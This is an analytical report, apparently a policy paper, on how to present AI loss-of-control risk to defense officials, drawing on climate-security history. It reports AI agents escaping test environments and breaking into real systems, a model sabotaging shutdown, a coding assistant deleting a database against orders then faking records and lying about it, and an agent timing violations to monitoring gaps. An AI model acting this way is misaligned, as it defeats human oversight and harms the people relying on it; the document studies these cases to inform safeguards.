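Coxon's past employment was awkward because the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred the use of Claude for autonomous killing in war or large-scale spying on Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk."

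The "supply-chain risk" label is more typically applied to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). The Defense Department had issued it under two legal authorities, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It complained that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

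The two sides were mainly arguing about whether a supplier may limit what the armed forces do with its product, not about loss of control. Pentagon officials regarded Anthropic's terms as an infringement on military authority. The military had also come to rely on the product. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes Central Command's use of Claude in combat during Operation Epic Fury. (Chaudhry is the FLI official who spoke at the survey launch.) By September 10, Michael said, the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

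The limits Anthropic wanted are fairly popular among security practitioners. In the IST survey, 56 percent supported a ban on AI systems using lethal force without human authorization, and 52 percent supported one on AI mass surveillance. The survey did not cover whether a company should be able to impose such limits on the armed forces. An officer can want a human to approve every strike and still think that Congress or the Pentagon should make that rule.

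The dispute probably makes it harder for AI companies to warn the Pentagon about their technology. Officials who see Anthropic as an unreliable supplier can easily interpret its warnings as another attempt to set terms. Coxon should have been protected from this suspicion because he had left the company and was attacking it, but Bloomberg's headline still called him an "Anthropic researcher."

### Agents in real systems

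In July and August 2026, AI companies and government testers disclosed several incidents in which advanced AI models broke through the limits set for them and acted on real systems. In the best known, an OpenAI agent being tested got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own cybersecurity tests, the British government's AI Security Institute reported another, and *Wired* reported that a Chinese model had escaped its test environment. The survey closed before these disclosures, so its answers can't reflect them.

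Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concluded that AI could now carry out a hack from start to finish, deceive human operators and collude with other AI systems, abilities that safety researchers had expected in theory. But many of the incidents happened during tests, and IST asked what instructions the models had been given, since a badly written test can make a model that is following instructions appear to defy them. Respondents to the survey had also warned that poor security would make other AI dangers worse. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, they thought basic security failures were likely to be the biggest cause of problems such as loss of control.

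Whether these incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, incidents that people contained without great damage would be "deviations." In February, IST's researchers classed earlier cases of AI deception only as warning signs. In the September press release, Tkeshelashvili called the summer's events "incidents involving loss of control of frontier models." The stronger wording is defensible because these events were more serious than the earlier ones, but an official who had learned the February definition would not know whether IST was still using it.

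The political response was quick but consisted mostly of letters. Advocacy groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. Members of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing from OpenAI, and state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." None of the American responses that IST lists came from the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, though those agencies may have acted in secret, and the victims IST names were outside the military.

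Another possible reason is that no agency was clearly responsible. Suppose instead that an AI model had found a weakness in widely used encryption. Protecting the government's codes is already the National Security Agency's job, and newer encryption standards exist, so the agency could tell people to switch sooner. Intelligence officers can also picture the enemy who would exploit the weakness. When an AI agent escapes from a test, it is less clear which agency should respond or what it should tell people to do.

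### From speeches to responsible offices

The clearest statement by the head of an intelligence agency came from Sir Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. In his annual speech on October 16, 2025, he raised the possibility that autonomous AI systems might one day "evade human oversight and control." According to The Independent, he said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" but thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm. A House of Lords Library briefing for members of Parliament quotes the speech and adds that the likelihood and impact of loss of control are uncertain.

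On the five signs of adoption, this counts as a mention and arguably as an assessment, because McCallum also said that British intelligence had begun work on the risk. Outsiders can't tell how many people are working on it. The Pentagon's January strategy also counts as a mention, though it accepts the risk. The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 names loss of control explicitly, but it binds nobody until it passes. Stix and colleagues cite California's law as one of several recent legal frameworks that address the subject. Such laws are evidence of interest among legislators but not necessarily within defense ministries.

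American defense institutions more often assess parts of the problem under other names. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress called for a standard framework for assessing AI models. That framework might detect deceptive or uncontrollable behavior if it includes tests for it. The Internet Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, ranked eight AI risks for defense contractors and did not list loss of control. But two of the three risks it rated critical were AI agents' use of software tools and people's tendency to trust automated results too readily. Either could contribute to a loss of control.

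Rules and plans are changing, but not always toward more caution. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and to adopt advanced AI models faster. The rewrite could strengthen or loosen human control. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a clause in its fiscal 2027 defense bill that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The clause omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. In the IST survey, 96 percent of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, so this may be the easiest point to agree on. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National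 Defense Authorization*).

Spending is harder to trace. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* begins with the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and it highlights additions that include munitions, drones and missile defense. Money that reduced the risk of losing control of AI would probably be listed under testing or cybersecurity, just as money to raise a pier can be listed under flood repair. Survey respondents complained of chronic underinvestment in testing, which leaves the government to accept companies' claims about their models without verifying them.

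The office closest to being responsible for loss of control is the AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress also created in the fiscal 2026 act. Its name suggests that it has to consider more powerful AI than the Pentagon uses today. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues group it with the administration's efforts to remove barriers to adoption, and a committee with that purpose could work for years without treating loss of control as its responsibility. Goodman's environmental security office similarly spent most of the 1990s on polluted bases rather than climate change. The committee would count as the fifth sign if it had to report on loss of control and could act on a warning. Respondents to the IST survey, some of them serving officials, saw no mechanism anywhere in the government for acting on such a warning.

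## Where does the comparison between climate change and AI fail?

Warning the Pentagon about AI loss of control is harder than warning it about climate change, because the system that escapes control could be one the Pentagon has just bought. In 2007 the generals could ask it to prepare for rising seas without asking it to give up anything it wanted. The climate record is also a less reliable guide because AI involves rivalry with China, weaker evidence, a shorter timetable, and warnings from people with commercial interests. In other ways, AI may be the easier case.

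### The Pentagon wants this technology

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for robotic warfare that should be in place by October 2027. Turse (2026) reports in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* that it will have its own staff, budget and power to buy weapons. AI as a weapon will therefore have money and an office responsible for it, while loss of control has received little more than mentions and some analysis.

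Climate policy met this kind of resistance in 1997, when the Pentagon thought the Kyoto treaty would cut its flying hours and fought for exemptions. *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!* (McLaren and Corry, 2023) describes a broader version of this reaction, in which people treat climate policy itself as a threat to a way of life that depends on fossil fuels. Armed forces wanted the fuel that was warming the climate, though not the warming itself. For any proposal to slow or limit military AI, 1997 is probably a better guide than 2007, because Hegseth could keep flood protection without giving up a weapon, whereas six months of extra testing would delay a weapon by six months.

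The conflict is weaker when AI works badly, because no commander wants a drone he can't recall. But the Pentagon has to test a system to find out whether it works, and Hegseth suggested testing weapons on the battlefield whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Turse that the new command's purpose was to "cut out the oversight" such systems need.

### A rival might get there first

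The United States could protect its bases from rising seas without anyone else's agreement, because a raised pier in Virginia works whatever China does. Some precautions against loss of control are similar, such as keeping a manual backup for supply planning. Slowing down is different, because officials may think a rival will use the time to catch up. The Pentagon made this argument in its January strategy, which judged the risk of moving too slowly to be greater than the risk of imperfect alignment. Slowing down is therefore more like cutting emissions, on which the military made less progress.

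According to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon, but they accept that the competition could include a race in military applications. The review also describes a model in which spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

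*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, warns against assuming that a rival will never cooperate. Many in the climate movement long saw China as obstructing climate action, and it now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels. But selling solar panels is profitable, so this is weak evidence of whether China would give up an advantage in AI.

### There is no tide gauge

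The generals and Fingar's intelligence analysts could rely on climate scientists, who had decades of measurements and a standing body to summarize them. An analyst assigned to loss of control can read the International AI Safety Report, but the evidence consists of incidents, tests and forecasts that disagree as widely as the answers to the IST survey.

The risk of losing control of AI is also harder to measure than climate change. AI systems have sometimes deceived their operators, so a good test result may be misleading, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring sea level. General Sullivan's advice to act before the evidence is complete depended on a clear trend. AI systems are plainly becoming more capable, but there is no agreed measure of whether they are becoming harder to control.

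Although the warming was well measured, its link to war was disputed, so the climate evidence was not better than the AI evidence at every step. A briefer who says that an AI agent broke into a company's computers has stronger evidence than the generals had when they blamed drought for the war in Darfur.

### Many of the messengers sell it

The officers who warned about climate change in 2007 had retired and were not selling anything. Some of the best-known warnings about AI, however, come from current or former employees of companies like Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon announced awards of $200 million to each of those four in July 2025, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Goes to War*. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with his warning. Hubinger put the chance that AI will exterminate humanity at over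 10 percent, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*.

An official could take tech executives' warnings that AI might end the world as a confession, or as advertising for how powerful their products are. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points out that the executives are getting very rich in the meantime. The companies can also benefit from fear of China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that they play up foreign competition to avoid regulation at home, and that the idea of a race also appeals to policymakers who sincerely want security, because it offers a clear enemy and the prospect of victory.

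Coxon gave up his job, which should lend his warning some credibility. But many of the people who know advanced AI systems best still work for the companies that sell them. A retired general could give the warning without a financial stake, but he would probably have to get much of his technical information from those companies.

### Nine years to a directive

Almost nine years passed between the generals' report and the directive that gave Pentagon officials specific duties on climate change, and another three and a half before every base had to assess its own risks. On the same timetable, a report on loss of control published in December 2026 would lead to a directive in the autumn of 2035 and a planning standard in 2039, but Coxon was talking about the end of this decade. The climate record suggests that patient work on directives and building standards can survive a hostile government,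 but this helps only if there is enough time to do the work.

The military also learned from disasters at its bases. Langley raised its building standard after a hurricane flooded it, and the Pentagon could learn from minor AI incidents in the same way. But after a permanent loss of control, nobody could apply the lesson. The campaigner also doubts that minor incidents will teach much on their own. The essay describes the usual sequence after a climate disaster as shock, then a counterargument, then silence. The campaigner sees the same pattern after the Hugging Face break-in, when some people pointed out that it was a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off.

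A short timetable makes it harder for officials to leave the problem to their successors, but it also tempts campaigners to name dates, which can backfire. The 2003 climate scenario was mocked once its dates had passed. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, opponents will mock Coxon's post in the same way.

### Where AI may be the easier case

AI incidents are easier to attribute than storms, which the Pentagon found hard to link to climate change. The agent that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so Congress knew which company to question. Investigators may still argue about why an agent did something, especially if its instructions were badly written.

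AI also involves fewer people to persuade or regulate. The campaigner's essay contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two states that matter. It adds that the case for restraint is harder to make with AI, because people claim AI will cure cancer and nobody claimed that about fossil fuels.

Armed forces already know how to test dangerous equipment. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes the usual method. Engineers specify what a system is for and where it will operate, list the ways it could do harm there, and gather evidence that the risk is acceptably low. One scale engineers use has four levels. If a drone needs its automatic cutoff 10,000 times, the cutoff may fail between 100 and 1,000 times at level 1, and no more than about once at level 4.

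This method can only assess a system for a specific use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a language model assessed for drafting memos would need a separate assessment before it suggested targets. Khlaaf and Myers West also consider many claims about AI escaping its developers' control too speculative to test, but they accept that weaknesses in commercial models could lead to unlawful targeting and "a loss of human control" over military systems.

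AI has not become as partisan as climate change, though the parties do differ. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans said in September 2026 that the risks of AI were very serious. But in another poll that month, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The Associated Press story on the same poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), describes worries that cross party lines. Answers depend a lot on how the question is worded. In an Anthropic survey that the campaigner's essay cites, rogue AI was the least common worry, at 27 percent, while 64 percent worried about job losses.

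Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI yet. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported in mid-September that voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. Three weeks later, the poll reported in *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) gave Democrats a small advantage, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. Navigator also found that opinion of AI had moved from nine points unfavorable to one point favorable within a month. Some of that change may be noise, but opinion doesn't look settled. It could settle along party lines quickly, though, since climate change became more partisan in the seven years between the generals' two reports.

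### Would a security framing feed an arms race?

The most serious objection to calling AI a security matter is that officials might agree and respond by building it faster and in secret. The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his dissertation on why great powers often fail to act together against dangers to everyone (the abstract appears in a memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*). He called this problem "macrosecuritization failure." Macrosecuritization means securitizing a danger on behalf of a group larger than a single nation, in this case all of humanity.

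There is no world government to act for humanity, so success depends on agreement among the great powers. Sears argued that their leaders face two competing accounts of the danger. In one, the technology threatens everyone, so countries should restrain themselves together. In the other, a rival with the technology would threaten the nation, so the nation should get it first. Leaders who accept the second account fear their rivals more than the shared danger. Which account prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the domestic groups promoting each account have, and what leaders believe.

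Sears studied attempts to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the treaty banning biological weapons, and AI since 2014. The atomic case shows how the opportunity for control can pass. Leading scientists called for international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. That post summarizes *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work. By the time people widely recognized the danger, governments relied on nuclear weapons and would have found them hard to give up. Armed forces that reorganize around AI before people agree on the danger could find AI just as hard to give up.

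Both of Sears's accounts already appear in American documents on AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded the language of 25 texts. In a 2019 report by a national security commission, 10.7 percent of coded references were to militarization and 3.3 percent to regulation, and the report mentioned China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.6 percent were to militarization and 20.3 percent to regulation. A national security commission naturally writes about defense, but critics fear that defense officials will treat loss of control in military terms too. In 2024 another commission advised Congress to start a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks.

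Secrecy could also weaken the evidence. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) notes that researchers learn the limits and faults of commercial models by using them daily, and that security establishments can classify information and restrict who takes part. If the most advanced work became classified, outsiders would find fewer faults and might not hear about the next escape.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an AI race is already weakening safety standards. Engineers developed modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race, and they kept limits on risk despite competition with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, recommended that nuclear power cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. He thought engineers in a democracy should calculate risks and let society decide which to accept. AI companies instead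 propose their own limits, often in undefined terms such as "large-scale catastrophe." Khlaaf and Myers West blame the weaker standards on talk of "existential" risk as well as fear of China, since either can persuade officials that the usual standards don't apply.

### Security institutions are already involved

American forces have already used AI in combat, so keeping quiet about loss of control would not keep the technology out of military hands. Pentagon officials will decide what testing a system needs and which decisions must stay with people, whether or not anyone briefs them on loss of control. If they hear only about China, they have little reason to slow down.

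Security measures that a country takes for selfish reasons can also protect everyone. In an example from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, forcing AI companies to guard their models against Chinese theft would also make it harder for terrorists to get them. The United States ended its biological weapons program partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and states negotiated a ban only later. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also warn that a country that feared losing the AI race might bomb a rival's data centers.

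Rivals can sometimes agree on AI as well. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes how Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. This was an easy promise if neither side wanted to hand that decision to AI. An agreement to slow development would require both sides to give up much more.

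The reply is fairly convincing when the briefing presents the AI system itself as the danger, but much less so when it presents AI as a prize that China might win. Briefers can't fully control which message officers remember. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, urges military leaders not to treat the competition as another arms race. But it also calls artificial general intelligence "the ultimate asymmetric weapon," and an ambitious officer may be more interested in having such a weapon than in the advice against an arms race.

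### The false report about a Chinese ship

Other critics think talk of extinction distracts from the failures of AI that militaries already use. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

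Biddle complains that politicians, journalists and the AI industry paid little attention to the ship incident because they were too absorbed in whether rogue AI would end humanity. He has a point that many extinction scenarios are vague. But even if the incident got too little attention, that doesn't show that talk of extinction was the cause. Biddle also argues that the incident could itself have led to human extinction, through a war between nuclear powers, so he disagrees with the people he criticizes more about how extinction might happen than about how much is at risk.

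The ship incident also resembles an early stage of the gradual loss of control that IST describes. Somebody evidently caught this error in time. An official worried about false reports and one worried about losing control would both want a person to check the evidence before a ship sails. They might disagree later, if the models became so accurate that checking seemed a waste of time. The first official would be less worried because false reports would be rarer, while the second would still worry because fewer officers would know how to work without the model.

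## How can loss-of-control risk be put to a defense audience?

Anyone briefing a defense official on AI loss of control has to decide what to claim, who should say it, which scenario to describe, what evidence to show and what to ask for. Research offers only indirect guidance on each choice. The climate experiments were done on the public, the climate history concerns a different danger, and most of the advice on AI comes from people describing their own practice.

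### From the claim to the request

The safest claim is the narrowest one that still justifies the decision. The history of climate security supports this fairly well: the intelligence agencies' cautious judgment of 2008 has held up, while overstated claims about the link between drought and Syria's war helped opponents of climate policy. The survey experiments also support it, since messages mostly changed the belief closest to their content.

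A claim about AI also has to persuade people who disagree about what kind of technology it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute funded, describes three camps. One thinks AI is overhyped, another thinks it is powerful but manageable, like electricity, and the third expects increasingly autonomous systems that might escape control. Officials in all three camps can agree that a headquarters should be able to order fuel when its software fails, but only those in the third are likely to accept a plan that depends on superintelligence.

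The experiments on messengers conflict, so the best guide is the retired officers of 2007, who mostly kept to subjects they knew. For AI, Steve Kelly comes close to that model. A retired FBI agent and former senior director for cybersecurity and emerging technology on the National Security Council staff, he co-wrote IST's February 2026 paper on loss of control. In a Washington talk, *National Security & Defense* (Kelly, 2025), he began with what AI does well for armed forces, such as intercepting missiles that arrive too fast for people to react. He then discussed officers who trust AI advice so much that they lose the ability to reason without it, and only then systems that overcome their safeguards.

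Kelly also wondered whether Xi Jinping, whose commanders lack combat experience, might come to trust AI more than his generals. The example makes overreliance on AI vivid, but some listeners may remember only that China is moving fast. It is hard to know how well the talk worked. Kelly said some people he had spoken to at the event doubted that loss of control was real. The case for a messenger like him rests on judgment and on the analogy with 2007.

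The fate of the 2003 study suggests presenting several scenarios of varying severity rather than a single catastrophe set on a particular date. AI is harder to cover this way because nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list of outcomes is incomplete. It proposes a repeated process in which people describe a plausible disaster and analysts then estimate its losses and probability.

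Defense staffs do something similar in exercises. IST ran two tabletop exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident and concluded that there was a real gap in knowledge about its consequences. An exercise may also persuade better than a talk, because participants find out for themselves that nobody knows who is allowed to switch the system off. This is a judgment that a staff college could test.

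Documented incidents are probably better evidence than forecasts, provided the briefer includes the details that weaken them. In one experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Telling models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it in every model. A briefer who leaves out the effect of clearer instructions leaves it for a critic to find. Since the government can't verify AI companies' claims, an official may also put more trust in an incident that an outside victim can confirm.

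The advice on what to request has the strongest historical support. The 2007 board mostly asked for work that existing offices could do on their existing schedules, and officials did much of it. Similar requests are possible for AI. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) recommends limiting what an AI system can do and what it has permission to do. A defense agency can set these limits without deciding whether the system has goals of its own.

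RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* treats loss of control as a problem for emergency planners. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for containing a system that is already out of control, and for preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand it. From these, a briefer should choose a measure that the official already has the authority to carry out. Cybersecurity Dive reports that respondents to the IST survey named speed and legal frameworks as the biggest obstacles to confronting AI threats.

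### Watching for signs

Another method defense officials already know is indications and warning, which American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War. Analysts listed in advance what an enemy would do before attacking, such as massing troops near a border, and then watched for it. Each item on the list is called an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is called an indication.

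In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed seven indicators for loss of control:

- Scheming: the system covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: it finds and exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- Deception: it creates false beliefs by lying or leaving things out.
- Self-preservation: it avoids shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorized resource acquisition: it obtains access, permissions or outside help beyond its limits.
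- Goal misgeneralization: it competently pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right.
- Drift: it gradually loses safe behavior after deployment.

They found documented cases of all seven. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely said the data could not be restored.

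They also proposed a warning scale, modeled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any indicators. At level 1, indicators appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems that people are using, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several such systems. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work.

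A shared scale would let officials agree on responses before an incident. It could also help with a problem that a veteran of counterterrorism and cyberdefense described in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). He wrote that signs of danger are often visible, but nobody assembles them into a picture compelling enough to prompt action.

The scale needs clearer definitions before anyone could use it that way. The description of level 4 also mentions strategic concealment and three or more indicators in a single case. IST found three indicators in the coding assistant's behavior, along with concealment and harm. That incident alone reached level 4 if any one of the listed conditions is enough, but it was an isolated case at level 2 if all of them are necessary. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is just as hard to place, because it was being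 tested but the system it entered was real. IST took no position on the current level, so its example doesn't settle how to read the scale.

The lack of an enemy causes deeper problems. The US military defines an indicator in terms of an adversary's intention or capability, and watching for indicators worked in the Cold War partly because armies can't invade without visible preparations, which an AI system may not need. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that future systems could cause loss of control in unforeseen ways, that systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that they act faster than people can respond.

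All seven indicators also describe the behavior of machines. A headquarters could gradually hand its supply planning to software that behaves as intended without any of them appearing. A defense version should therefore add indicators about people, such as how often staff correct the system's output and how long ago they last worked without it. This information is easier to collect than intelligence on a foreign army, because the headquarters can inspect its own records.

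### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American security agencies often describe risk with a formula, which the Federation of American Scientists applies to AI:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The risk formula combines threat (the actors that could cause harm), vulnerability (the weaknesses they could exploit) and consequence (the damage). It helps officials see that they can reduce a risk without eliminating its source. Vaccination, for example, greatly cut the risk from polio, although the virus still exists. For AI in a headquarters, vulnerability is probably the easiest factor to change, since officials decide how much access a system gets and whether anyone checks its work.

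The federation breaks threat down further into intent × capability, which doesn't work when there is no hostile actor. The sea has no intent, so the formula gives zero threat, and therefore zero risk, for a base that floods every year. The obvious fix is to replace threat with the probability that the harmful event happens, whatever the cause. An official can then estimate how often an AI system exceeds its limits without first deciding whether it intended to.

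A second difficulty is harder to fix. When a terrorist threatens a power station, the threat and the vulnerability are separate, but with a powerful AI system, the vulnerability may create the threat, because weak oversight may make the system dangerous. The federation accepts that threat and vulnerability can blur, and calls the formula a heuristic, not a literal equation. Cox (2008) had already warned in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that such methods could misdirect spending on protection against terrorism.

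One reason is that multiplying the factors ignores any connection between them. Suppose an AI agent tries to exceed its permissions on 10 days out of 100, and its monitoring is down on 10 days out of 100. If the two are unrelated, the agent succeeds on about one day in 100. But if the agent can detect when monitoring is down and tries only then, it succeeds on all 10 of those days. The averages are the same in both cases, so the formula would understate the risk tenfold in the second. This worry is realistic because OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models acted covertly less often when they detected that they were being evaluated.

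### One risk, two briefings

Consider how two briefers might present loss of control to an official who tests and fields AI systems for a military headquarters. Both briefings are invented. The first might go like this:

> Leading scientists believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction, perhaps by 2030. The department is adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. It must treat this risk as a top national security priority.

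The official might agree with the whole briefing and still find nothing in it he can act on. He can't check the date it gives or tell whether the software on his desk brings loss of control any closer. The briefing seems to suggest only that he stop adopting AI, and his superiors have ordered him to adopt it.

The second briefer starts from a decision that the official has to make anyway:

> In March you will decide whether the supply-planning agents may issue orders without a person's approval. If you allow it, we think that within a year the headquarters would likely be unable to manage its supplies by hand for three days. Our confidence is moderate because officers who know the manual method are retiring, but nobody has tested whether the others can use it. The agents might also conceal mistakes, as a commercial coding assistant did in 2025. We have low confidence in any estimate of how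 often yours would. Some specialists believe that much more capable systems could escape human control and kill everyone. We can't rule that out, and your decision in March would not prevent it. Warning signs for the headquarters would include staff approving almost every order unchanged, records that do not match warehouse counts, requests for access the agents do not need, and manual drills that take longer each time. We recommend that a person keep approving orders until the headquarters has worked for three days without the agents.

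In the second briefing, "likely" describes the chance that manual skills will be lost, and "moderate confidence" describes how good the evidence for that is. The signs still need thresholds. For instance, the official and the briefer might agree that the agents lose their authority to place orders if their records differ from the warehouse count by more than 2 percent for a week. Without a figure agreed in advance, busy staff at headquarters can explain away almost any discrepancy.

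This version takes far more work, because the briefer has to know the particular system and when the decision is due. Its requests are also so modest that the official could fulfill all of them without reducing the larger danger. Preferring it is a judgment, based mainly on how the generals in 2007 fitted their requests to the Pentagon's routines.

### What is the precaution worth?

The official will want to know how much to pay for a manual backup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supply system has a 5 percent chance of a failure that would cost $5 billion. The expected loss is 0.05 × $5 billion, or $250 million. If the backup cuts the chance to 4 percent, the expected loss falls by $50 million, so the backup is worth buying at any price up to that amount.

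He can also calculate how likely failure must be to justify buying the backup. If the backup costs $2 million, it pays for itself as long as the chance of failure is above 0.2 percent, since $2 million ÷ (0.2 × $5 billion) = 0.002. A colleague who puts the chance at 1 percent and another who puts it at 20 percent can both support the purchase without agreeing on the probability.

This works less well when estimates are far apart. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a skeptical group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. If opinions about the supply system differed as much, estimates of the same backup's value would range from $1 million to $250 million.

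Lohn thinks some of this disagreement comes from forcing two kinds of uncertainty into one number. He imagines a die with only three of its six sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, and up to four in six could. Someone asked for a single probability might reasonably say one in three, the share among the visible sides. Lohn calls the one-in-six figure "belief," meaning the strength of the evidence in favor, and the four-in-six figure "plausibility," meaning what remains after removing the evidence against. The gap between these two figures represents ignorance.

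An expert's estimate of 5 percent can hide the same gap. It might mean 5 percent support for a failure and 95 percent against. It might also mean 1 percent support, 19 percent against and 80 percent ignorance, since 1 is 5 percent of the 20 that isn't ignorance. In the second case, belief is 1 percent and plausibility is 81 percent, so the backup could be worth as little as $10 million or as much as $810 million. An official should probably then spend first on tests. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the outcome will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

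Some critics would stop using probability estimates for human extinction altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction by AI is so unlike any past event that estimates of its probability are not justified well enough to guide policy.

Even with an agreed probability, the calculation would not help an official choose between measures if the loss has no practical limit. If each of eight billion lives is given an invented value of $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A measure that cut a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by a fifth would then be worth $16 billion, and if the chance were one in a thousand, it would be worth $16 trillion. Anyone who also counts future generations can make the loss as large as they like. Every measure that might help is then worth any price, so the official can't rank them.

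The calculation can also support opposite policies. Someone who believes that a Chinese lead in AI would raise the risk of extinction by one in a million can use the same calculation to justify building AI faster. IST's argument that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should compel action has the same weakness.

For losses on this scale, an official could set a limit on acceptable risk and refuse to field a system until its developers show that its risk is below the limit. This still requires estimating a probability, but the people who want to field the system have to produce and defend the estimate.

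### The case for saying "extinction"

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, starts with the worst case. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti describes meeting hundreds of lawmakers "to inform them, without mincing words, about what is at stake." This approach has succeeded more than a cautious briefer might expect.

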